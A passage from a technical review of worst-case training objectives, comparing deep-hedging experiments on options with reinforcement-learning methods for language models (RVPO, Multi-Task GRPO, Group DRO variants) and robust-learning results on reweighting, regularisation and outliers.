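|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted-tail policy lost 43% less on the extreme paths and performed about the same on ordinary ones. However, in a separate comparison of four training runs, both methods reached about the same CVaR, the quantity they minimise, on validation paths. The fitted-tail method reached it faster and with less variation between runs.

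Pérez Mendoza and Godin selected the extreme paths by the size of the option's payoff rather than by the hedging loss, which could explain the difference. A policy that holds more of the asset does better when the price jumps but loses more when it falls, so it can look better on the selected paths without reducing its worst losses overall. They caution that the result does not show an equal reduction in risk across all paths.

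The fitted-tail policies did better on the extreme paths at all four training sizes, from 50,000 to 400,000 paths, and neither method improved steadily with more data. This suggests that scarce data doesn't fully explain the advantage, because if it did, the advantage should shrink as the training sample grows. All the test paths came from the same simulator as the training paths, so the experiment tests performance on rare events within a known regime, not under a change of regime.

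### Regime failures with real options

In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) tested hedging agents on real S&P 500 options in each year from 2015 to 2023. For each test year, the agents trained on data ending two years earlier, and the year in between was used to choose the model. In each episode, the agent holds a call for 21 trading days and shorts the index to hedge it. Its reward falls in proportion to each day's loss but does not rise with the size of a gain. This makes the agent averse to losses, but training still maximises the average reward over all sampled episodes, with no extra weight on bad years.

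The benchmark is the Black–Scholes hedge, which uses a standard formula to recalculate each day how much of the index to sell. In every test year, the agent sold less of the index on average than the formula required. When the index falls, investors usually expect more volatility, which raises the value of options and cushions the loss on the call. The Black–Scholes hedge is therefore larger than necessary. The agent learned its smaller hedge from data, without receiving the formula as an input.

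The table below compares the agent with the benchmark. Downside variance, unlike ordinary variance, counts only bad outcomes at the end of an episode. The percentages come from the log ratios Zernikov reports.

| Test year | Difference in reward | Change in downside variance | Change in ordinary variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | +1.95 | −55% | −16% |
| 2016 | +1.30 | −35% | −3% |
| 2017 | +0.41 | −15% | +21% |
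| 2018 | +0.52 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | +1.21 | −43% | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.50 | −49% | −1% |
| 2021 | +1.67 | −36% | +15% |
| 2022 | −1.91 | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | +0.10 | −15% | +69% |

The fall in downside variance was statistically significant in seven of the nine years. The reward was significantly better in five years and significantly worse in 2022.

In 2022 the index fell by 19.9%. On days when it fell, gains from rising expected volatility offset only 7.9% of the call's loss from the lower index, which was less than usual. The index and the call fell together in 54.7% of the daily intervals, more than in any other test year. In those intervals, the agent's hedge recovered 92% of the call's average loss, while the Black–Scholes hedge recovered about 101%. Two more training runs with different random seeds also had significantly worse rewards than the benchmark in 2022.

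The failure was different in 2023, when option prices followed the index so closely that the Black–Scholes hedge removed almost all the variation in results. The agent's smaller hedge left it exposed to a rising index, which produced some unusually good outcomes. Ordinary variance rose by 69% because it counts unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones, while downside variance fell.

The choice of score can change which window a worst-window objective emphasises. If each year were a window, an adversary using the agent's reward relative to the benchmark would put the most weight on 2022, which would train the policy to hedge falling markets more fully. If the score were ordinary variance relative to the benchmark, the adversary would put the most weight on 2023 instead and discourage the policy from keeping favourable exposure.

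The results also show why penalising daily losses differs from protecting against a bad regime. The agent relied on a relationship that usually held in its training data, and the loss penalty did not train it for a year in which that relationship weakened. Training drew episodes evenly from all eligible starting points, so years with more option data had more weight. A soft minimum over calendar years would not give years extra weight for having more data. It might also have produced a more cautious hedge if an earlier year resembled 2022, but Zernikov did not test such an objective.

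The agent's strategy was simple enough to write as a short formula. Zernikov fitted one to each year's network and traded it on the test data. The formula for 2019 is the Black–Scholes hedge plus the index's forward price divided by the strike, minus 1.063. Across the nine years, the formulas improved the reward over Black–Scholes by 1.13 on average, compared with 0.53 for the networks. The formulas also failed in 2022, so the networks' failure that year was not mainly due to their complexity.

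Finally, Zernikov took the policy trained for each test year and ran it unchanged on that year and every later year up to 2023, which gave 45 policy-year pairs. Downside variance was lower than under Black–Scholes in 36 pairs, significantly so in 13, and never significantly higher. Ordinary variance was lower in only 10 pairs and significantly higher in 17. Average profit per episode was higher than under Black–Scholes in 43 pairs, but the advantage in reward was much less stable. The pairs are far from independent, because all nine policies share training data and were tested on the same few years.

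## What language-model experiments show

Language-model researchers can test worst-case objectives more thoroughly than traders can, because they can repeat a training run with new random seeds and score each model on thousands of separate questions. The main experiments so far use open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current systems. The worst case in these experiments is a reward signal, task or group of prompts, not a period of time.

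MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues presented in 2024, takes the worst case over groups of people who disagree about what makes a good answer. Training on average human preferences can favour the majority, so the method aims to improve results for the group whose preferences the model serves worst. Montero and colleagues connect it to their own later method, RVPO, which takes the worst case over the separate rewards that a single answer receives.

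### How GRPO compares answers

Most of these experiments build on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a program or a judge model gives each answer a reward. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of four answers earn 1 and two earn 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

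When there are several rewards, the simplest approach is to add them up before this step, but rewards on a large scale can then dominate. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. Adding also discards information. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an answer with rewards of 1 and 0 gets the same total as one with 0 and 1. A variant called GDPO standardises each reward within the group before averaging. This puts the rewards on a common scale, but a high reward can still make up for a low one.

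### RVPO's soft minimum over rewards

Montero and colleagues, at Apple, keep GDPO's standardised rewards and replace their mean with a soft minimum. If an answer has standardised rewards Z₁ to Z_M, its advantage is

A = −(1/k) log [ (1/M) Σ exp(−k Z_j) ],

where k is the inverse of the temperature τ. Suppose one answer is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average on correctness and 1.5 below it on safety, while another is average on both. GDPO gives both an advantage of 0. At k = 2, RVPO gives the uneven answer −1.15 and the balanced one 0, so training favours the balanced answer. The program then standardises the advantages across the batch, which removes the soft minimum's downward shift.

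This differs from a soft minimum over windows because the adversary sets its weights separately for each answer and compares each reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Suppose 14 of 16 answers meet criterion A and only 2 meet criterion B. Failing A gives a standardised reward of −2.65, but failing B gives only −0.38. If an answer fails both, the adversary at k = 2 gives A about 93 times as much weight as B, even though the model is much weaker on B. If no answer meets B, the standardised rewards for B are all zero. RVPO therefore penalises answers that do unusually badly on some criterion, rather than concentrating on the model's weakest criterion.

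In their main experiment, Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt came with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria, and another language model judged whether an answer met each one. Over 300 training steps, k rose steadily from 0.5 to 2. They trained every combination of method and model size with five random seeds and tested the models every 50 steps on HealthBench's 5,000 questions. The table gives the mean score at each run's best checkpoint, followed by the mean at the end of training.

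| Training signal | 3B: best / end | 7B: best / end | 14B: best / end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge (GRPO) | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of criteria (GRPO) | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| Mean of standardised criteria (GDPO) | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Hard minimum | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
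| Mean minus variance | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

At 14B, the soft minimum beat GDPO by 0.047 at the best checkpoint and 0.175 at the end of training. Judging by the spread between seeds, these gaps are about 2.9 and 4.1 standard errors, which is stronger evidence than DeePM can provide from a single market history. The soft minimum's lead over the hard minimum was only about 1.5 standard errors on each measure at 14B but about 3 at 7B, so most of the evidence for preferring a smooth objective to a hard one comes from the 7B runs.

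GDPO may also be a weak baseline. At 14B, plain GRPO with one overall score from the judge reached 0.242, within 1.3 standard errors of the soft minimum's score. In separate coding experiments, Hu and colleagues found that GDPO and GRPO had almost the same average score at three of four model sizes. Standardising the rewards separately therefore does not reliably improve results by itself, and part of RVPO's gain may come from fixing a weakness that GDPO introduced.

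Every method scored lower at the end of training than at its best checkpoint, and GDPO at 7B fell from 0.192 to 0.022. The soft minimum's largest advantage was limiting this decline, which matters less to a developer who tests checkpoints regularly and keeps the best one.

### Where RVPO did not help

At 7B, subtracting the variance from the mean gave almost the same scores as the soft minimum, and plain GRPO with an overall score did about as well at the end. This variance penalty did worse at the other two sizes, perhaps because it gives a negative weight to any standardised reward more than 0.5 above the answer's own average.

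Montero and colleagues chose the settings for both methods using 7B results on the medical task, without separate development data. They then used the same settings at 3B and 14B, so the results at those sizes are a fairer test.

In a second experiment, models learned to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for correct formatting. RVPO learned the format sooner than GDPO, but its final accuracy was no better. Both methods averaged 71.9% with 1.5B parameters, while RVPO averaged 80.4% and GDPO 80.7% with 3B. Individual runs varied by about 0.4 points.

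Training on science prompts also gave no clear gain on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. At 14B, RVPO's best checkpoint scored 38.4% and GDPO's 39.4%. Each figure comes from one run and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the test could detect only a large difference.

### Evidence on the temperature

Montero and colleagues compared temperatures at 7B with one training run per setting.

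| k | τ | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | ∞ | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| ∞ (hard minimum) | 0 | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 rising to 2 | 2 falling to 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| 1 rising to 2 | 1 falling to 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

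The best-checkpoint scores peak at k = 2 and k = 5, which fits the idea that an intermediate temperature works best, but the final scores show no clear pattern. The two annealed schedules in the table differ only in their starting k, yet one had the highest final score and the other fell to zero. Over five seeds, the chosen schedule averaged 0.214 and 0.152, well below the single-run scores that led to its selection. Such a drop is common after picking the best of many noisy results. No constant k was tested over five seeds, so it is unclear whether annealing helped.

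They also give a rule of thumb for choosing k. At high temperatures, the soft minimum subtracts about k/2 times the variance of an answer's standardised rewards. Setting this penalty equal to the typical size of the lowest reward gives

k = 2 × average of |lowest Z| / average variance of Z.

In these runs, the rule's value of k settled near 4.4 within a few steps, a temperature of about 0.23. This value is a guide to the scale of k rather than an optimum, because the approximation behind the rule is poor at such a low temperature. The standardised rewards of a single answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 under GDPO, which would put the noise threshold between 0.25 and 0.33 for 5 to 17 criteria. The rule's temperature is slightly below this range, while the chosen schedule stops at τ = 0.5, well above it.

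### Noisy judges and lost priorities

To test the effect of an unreliable judge, Montero and colleagues added random errors to the judge's verdicts on the criterion where their 3B models were consistently weakest. Without errors, this criterion received 1.01 times an equal share of the weight under the soft minimum and 0.92 times under the hard minimum, confirming that RVPO gives the weakest criterion almost no extra weight. At a noise rate of 0.5, its share rose to 1.19 times under the soft minimum and 2.10 times under the hard minimum. If the rate is the chance of reversing a verdict, both methods gave the criterion more weight when the verdicts on it were random.

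The noise caused no detectable harm on HealthBench, where scores changed by between −0.007 and +0.008. But the test was mild, because with ten criteria even 2.10 times an equal share is only 21% of the weight, and errors that vary randomly from answer to answer tend to cancel out over many prompts. The experiment did not cover consistent errors that the model could exploit, such as a judge always favouring long answers.

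Standardising the rewards also removes the difference in weight between criteria. The training data gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3. Multiplying a yes-or-no reward by 0.3 also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by 0.3, so the standardised reward doesn't change and both criteria count equally. Applying the weights after standardisation avoids this. In single runs with a 7B model, this change raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204 without such weights. If this result held up over several seeds, a mean weighted after standardisation would have prevented the late decline as effectively as the soft minimum did. RVPO scored lower when the weights were applied this way.

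Wang and colleagues instead weight each reward by how far its average is from the maximum. They standardise the rewards as GDPO does, then multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its range and γ sets how strong the effect is. With γ = 1, a formatting reward averaging 0.9 has its weight multiplied by 0.1, and a correctness reward averaging 0.4 has its weight multiplied by 0.6. This method is closer to an adversary over windows, because the weights depend on how well the model does on each reward overall.

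On mathematics benchmarks, the method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on one competition test. But it can keep giving weight to a reward that no model could raise further, just as training on raw window scores can.

### Multi-Task GRPO

When the worst case is taken over tasks, the adversary needs a score that shows how well the model does on each one. GRPO's loss can't serve as that score. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, point out that every advantage is zero when the answers to a prompt are all wrong or all right. The loss can therefore be the same for a task the model has failed and one it has mastered. More generally, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, and before an update begins, the reward part of GRPO's objective is their average, so it is zero whatever the success rate.

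The weights therefore depend on each task's average reward. The derivation starts from maximising the average over tasks while keeping any two tasks within ε of each other. Turning that constraint into a penalty gives an adversary that is penalised by ε for each unit of weight it moves. It takes all the weight from any task that scores more than ε above the worst one, and none from tasks closer to it. A soft minimum would instead shift the weight gradually as the gap grows.

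Setting ε = 0 gives strict worst-task training. This was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model with three kinds of puzzle: Countdown (arithmetic), Zebra (logic) and ARC (finding the rule behind a set of examples). The weight of the worst task rose quickly towards one and stayed there until another task became worse, so training concentrated on one task at a time. Countdown received almost no weight after the early steps. Both worst-task and average accuracy were low.

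Their solution changes both the weights and the sampling:

1. For each task, add its latest improvement to λ times its average reward. Tasks with low totals gain weight. A large λ favours the lowest-scoring task, while a small one favours tasks that have stopped improving.
2. Discard prompts whose advantages are all zero, and keep drawing new ones until each task's share of the remaining batch matches its weight, up to a limit on the number of attempts.

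Neither a mastered task nor one the model cannot learn shows improvement, so the reward term has to distinguish them. The sampling step matters because tasks lose different numbers of prompts to zero advantages. With the new weights but no sampling step, ARC had an average weight of 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts.

The results on the three puzzles show what each part contributed. DAPO, one of the comparison methods, also discards prompts with zero advantages and loosens GRPO's limit on update size, but it does not adjust the balance between tasks.

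| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Equal weights with the new sampling | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method reached 58.8% accuracy on the worst task and had a higher average than DAPO. It beat GRPO by 28.5 points on the worst task, but DAPO, which has no adversary, beat GRPO by 22.3. Adding adaptive weights to the new sampling raised worst-task accuracy by 4.2 points. With 200 test problems per task, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Ramesh and colleagues do not report repeated seeds. This experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that the adversary helps.

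The larger experiments strengthen the evidence for the method. On nine tasks, it reached 46.3% accuracy on the worst task, about 6 percentage points above DAPO and 16 above GRPO, but this setting lowered average accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions, worst-task accuracy was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO. A smaller λ reduced this to 33.1% but improved the average. On the three puzzles, the extra sampling made each step about 10% slower, but the method reached 50% worst-task accuracy in 39 hours, compared with 98 for DAPO.

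The closest test of a soft adversary used average rewards alone and added a term that pulled the weights towards equality, which has much the same effect as raising the temperature. With a very weak pull, the weights still collapsed. On the three puzzles, a stronger pull gave about the same worst-task accuracy as the improvement-based method and a higher average. On nine tasks, a moderate pull did better on the worst task than the comparison methods, but not better than the improvement-based method with a large λ.

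### Grouping prompts by difficulty

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, researchers at Tencent sort mathematics prompts into ten bins according to how often the model finds a correct answer in eight attempts. A prompt changes bins only when its success rate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so that random variation does not keep moving it back and forth. They tested two controllers, each on its own:

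- Prompt-GDRO multiplies the advantages in each bin by a weight that grows exponentially with the bin's smoothed average loss. In its idealised form, this minimises the entropic risk over bins.
- Rollout-GDRO varies the number of answers per prompt from 2 to 12, with an average of 4, and does not change the weights.

The second controller aims to reduce noise in the gradient. If one answer contributes variance v in a given bin, n answers reduce it to about v/n. For a fixed total number of answers, the best n is proportional to √v. Suppose half the prompts have a variance of 1 and the other half 9. With an average of 4 answers per prompt, the best split gives 2 to each prompt in the first half and 6 to each in the second, which lowers the average variance from 1.25 under an equal split to 1.0.

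Both controllers raised the share of test questions that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. These results come from each run's best checkpoint.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These gains are not clear evidence for worst-case training. Prompt-GDRO's adversary relies on GRPO's loss, which is ambiguous for the reasons described above. If the program measures that loss before an update, its reward term is zero in every bin, so the bins can differ only in the penalty for moving away from the original model. The listed settings also divide each bin's average loss by the bin's share of the batch, which magnifies the losses of rare bins regardless of their difficulty.

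In the published summary of the weights, the adversary put more weight on bins 6 to 8, where the model succeeds about 60% to 90% of the time, than on bin 0, where it almost always fails. The researchers call bins 6 to 8 the "reasoning frontier". This differs from training on the worst group, though concentrating on prompts the model usually solves may be a good way to teach it. Rollout-GDRO gained about as much without reweighting any bin.

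In a small study on MATH, a set of competition problems, GRPO solved 33.9% of problems in the worst group on the first attempt, an ordinary Group DRO method solved 37.7%, and Prompt-GDRO solved 39.6%. The ordinary method's weights concentrated on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO's remained spread over about 24. This suggests that spreading the adversary's weights over more groups can help the worst group, but the two robust methods differ by only 1.9 points.

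### What carries over to time windows

Reward channels are the least like time windows, because reweighting them does not change the situations the model faces. RVPO's results are therefore weak evidence about a change of regime. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses individual examples in place of windows, giving more weight to the attacks that cause the highest losses. An attack does change the model's input, but it does not represent a lasting set of conditions.

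The examples in a difficulty bin change as the model learns, whereas the returns in a bad quarter stay the same. Tasks are closer to regimes, since each has its own stable link between answers and rewards. But a program can often generate more examples of a task, so tasks resemble simulator settings more than quarters of market history.

Because those returns are fixed, RVPO's noise test also has limited relevance to trading. A soft minimum that is robust to a judge's new errors on each answer could still overfit to chance events in a single quarter.

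The collapse onto one task should carry over to trading, because it comes from how a hard minimum assigns weights. The gap between a task's weight and its effect on training should carry over too, because gradients differ in length from window to window. A trading researcher should therefore record each window's weight multiplied by its gradient's length, as well as the weight alone.

Temperatures from language-model experiments do not carry over directly to quarterly Sharpe ratios. RVPO's final τ of 0.5 is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of an answer's standardised rewards, but only a quarter of the sampling error of a quarterly Sharpe ratio, which puts it below the noise threshold.

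## When the gains do not carry over to new regimes, and how to test for it

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of change that a machine learning model can face after training. For a policy, subpopulation shift means that some familiar regimes become more common, and domain generalisation means facing regimes that the training data did not contain. The soft minimum addresses subpopulation shift, because its adversary reweights the training windows. It can fail at that task too, but those failures are usually visible in the training logs.

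### Regimes missing from the record

An adversary with a finite KL budget can only reweight windows already in the record, so training against it does not directly protect a policy from a new regime. It can even make the policy do worse there. Suppose a policy chooses a hedge of size h between 0 and 1, and the record has three windows from a rising market, each scoring 2 − 2h, and one from a falling market, scoring −2 + 3h. The average score is highest at h = 0, while the minimum is highest at h = 0.8, where every window scores 0.4. If the next regime is a sharp rebound that scores 1 − 4h, the unhedged policy scores 1.0 and the policy trained on its worst window scores −2.2.

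*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves a related result for Group DRO. A group left out of the worst-case objective can have a higher loss than it would if the policy were trained on the average. In the proof, the average still includes the omitted group's data, so the result applies to a regime that is in the record but has no window of its own, such as a two-week crash inside a calm year.

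More training on familiar conditions does not close the gap. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) describes an ordinary classifier trained from scratch on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs. Its training accuracy reached 93% after 300 passes through the data. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, reached 29% on photographs from familiar conditions, but on photographs from new conditions it levelled off at around 10% after about 100 passes.

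The adversarial weights carry no information about regimes missing from the training data, so only a test on a held-out regime can reveal a policy's weakness in new ones. The main remedy is to add older data, data from other markets or simulated crises to the training set. Zhai and colleagues likewise recommend more training data or a better starting point, such as a model already trained on a large dataset.

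Splitting existing data into finer groups is a poor substitute for data from new regimes. In an experiment on cell images, *Who Needs Labels?* found that worst-group training scored 52.5% when the groups were cell lines but 42.3% when they were the laboratory plates that held the cells. It concludes that groups must be relevant to the task and that very fine groups fragment training.

### Networks that fit every window

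A large network can perform almost perfectly on all its training groups and still do badly on new examples from some of them. The adversary uses only the training scores, so it then has nothing left to correct.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, demonstrated this on three datasets, each with a misleading pattern that fails in a small group:

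- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds on artificial backgrounds. Only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the second follows from the first. In 1,521 pairs it does follow despite containing a word such as "never", which usually signals a contradiction.

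Each network was trained to minimise the average loss and, separately, with Group DRO. Both methods were run under standard settings and then with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Forms of regularisation include the L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, and early stopping. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Setting | Waterbirds: average / Group DRO | CelebA: average / Group DRO | MultiNLI: average / Group DRO |
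|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | not in the comparison |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Under standard settings, every network reached at least 99% training accuracy on its worst group, and Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The table from Sagawa and colleagues shows a 17-point gain on Waterbirds, although they say Group DRO brought no improvement in this setting.

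Regularisation alone did not help either. On Waterbirds, a strong L2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% for the network trained on average loss. When a network cannot fit every example, minimising average loss sacrifices accuracy on the rare group. Group DRO instead prioritises the group with the highest loss, and regularisation helps the resulting gains carry over to new examples.

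Comparing the two objectives under the same strong regularisation exaggerates Group DRO's benefit, because that setting suits only Group DRO. A fairer comparison tunes the penalty and stopping point separately for each method, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. Sagawa and colleagues did this, and also compared a method that uses fixed weights to give each group equal influence.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Average loss | Fixed equal weights | Group DRO |
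|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights produced more than 85% of Group DRO's gain on the two image datasets. The remaining differences are about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors, so an adversary may add little once the groups are weighted equally. But on MultiNLI, fixed weights did worse than the plain average, and only Group DRO helped. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points across the three datasets.

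The clearest sign of this failure is that training scores are all high and nearly equal while held-out scores remain uneven. The effective number of windows is then close to B, which looks healthy, but plotting each window's training score beside the score of a held-out window from the same regime shows the problem.

Small groups tend to have the largest gaps between training and test results. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

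Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment has no effect when all windows have the same length, because it adds the same constant to every score and so leaves the weights unchanged. When lengths differ, it gives more weight to short windows, which also have the noisiest scores. The adjustment suits groups that a network memorises. Agarwal and Zhang's variant of regret instead gives uncertain estimates less influence, which suits groups that look bad by chance.

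### Why the weights stop mattering

Zhai and colleagues explain why methods with very different weights can end at the same model. Their simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on squared errors:

1. Each update moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The weights change how far the model moves along each input, but it can never move in any other direction.
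2. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one point that the model can reach this way fits every example perfectly.
3. Any choice of weights that brings the training error to zero must therefore end at that point. The weights affect only the route.

One experiment used six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, training with fixed loss weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They still reached the same solution as each other with a small L2 penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, their solutions differed, but none fitted the data perfectly any more.

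The result extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. If the example weights settle at positive values, the gap between the predictions of a reweighted network and an average-trained one shrinks to zero as the width grows. With an L2 penalty, the gap is at most proportional to √ε when the training error falls below ε. A penalty weak enough to leave the training error near zero therefore cannot make the two networks' predictions differ much.

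Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is limited to very wide networks and training without early stopping. It also applies to prediction errors, which a network can reduce to zero, and not to Sharpe ratios. But a trading policy that had the highest possible score in every window would maximise the mean, the soft minimum and the minimum alike, so the choice among these objectives matters less the closer a policy comes to memorising its windows.

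Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this account and clarifies the role of early stopping. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*) trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under the ordinary loss, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the rare from each other at step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it learned all three distinctions at a similar pace by step 70.

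In their simplified model, this happens because the network learns distinctions among common classes about √R times as fast as those among rare classes, where R is the ratio of class sizes. With R = 10, that is about 3.2 times as fast. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency cancels the difference exactly. Training with or without these weights eventually reaches the same solution, so the weighting helps only if training stops before then.

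*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the effect of importance weighting also faded on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and that an L2 penalty restored part of it. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) avoids the problem by retraining only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit all the training data, so the importance weights continue to have an effect.

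In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, with nine categories as groups. Standard Group DRO lowered the main F1 score by an average of 1.9 points for the models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but raised it by 0.8 points for the 70-billion model. If excess parameters were the main obstacle, the largest model should have gained least. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that noisy group losses in small batches hurt the smaller models more.

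Their own method smooths each group's loss over many batches and raises the weight of hard groups without lowering the weight of the others. It improved the main score by 1.1 to 2.2 points for the three larger models. They report a gain at all four sizes, but their tables show a drop from 77.86 to 77.78 for the smallest. When they increased weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, from 0.01 to 0.1 on the 3-billion-parameter model, the validation loss also fell in all nine groups.

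### Bad data attracts the weight

The adversary gives more weight to periods with low scores, including those whose scores are low because of bad data. Suppose a quarter has a mean daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 0.5%, for an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If one of its 63 days wrongly shows a return of −10%, perhaps because the program mishandled a switch between futures contracts, the ratio becomes −1.29. At τ = 0.5, that single error multiplies the quarter's weight relative to the others by about 300.

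Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*DORO*, 2021) used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, to test how much outliers matter. Training on CVaR, or on a related worst-case objective, gave lower and less stable accuracy than training on the average loss. They then trained an ordinary model and deleted the 200 training examples with the highest losses, doing this five times in total. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the worst-case methods became accurate and stable. When they reversed 20% of the labels in this cleaned data, average-loss training got only slightly worse, but the worst-case methods got much worse.

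Deleting high-loss examples also removes hard but genuine ones, so the first test alone doesn't prove that errors caused the trouble. The reversed labels are stronger evidence because the researchers knew what they had changed.

The proposed remedy, DORO, discards a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, averaged over 5 or 10 seeds.

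| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO improved on CVaR in all three cases, although it beat average-loss training on COMPAS by only 0.3 points. It also adds a setting to tune, the fraction of examples it discards. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at 0.5%, and discarding too many examples lowered both worst-group and average accuracy.

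Trimming windows is much riskier than trimming CelebA images. CelebA has over 160,000 examples, so removing 0.5% leaves plenty of hard ones, but removing one quarterly window out of 64 may remove the only crisis in the record. For four windows scoring 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, dropping the worst raises the soft minimum at τ = 1 from 0.04 to 0.99, and the objective no longer rewards improvement on that window. Correcting or limiting suspicious daily returns within a window is safer than dropping the whole window.

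*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) finds that its objective still tends to overemphasise outliers even though it is smooth, and adds a trimming step like DORO's.

Recent theory treats errors in past data and changes in future conditions as separate problems. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that combining outlier protection with objectives such as CVaR can backfire, because those objectives give extreme points more weight. Their method instead estimates the result for clean data and guards against nearby distributions, measured by Wasserstein distance. If a fraction ε of the data is corrupt, the error is proportional to √ε, but the proof covers only linear-type models with convex losses.

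Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, study a setting closer to the soft minimum, in which an adversary reweights groups and incurs a divergence penalty. They prove that their algorithm stays within a constant factor of the best solution even with arbitrary label errors. Their model is a single artificial neuron, which is much simpler than a trading network.

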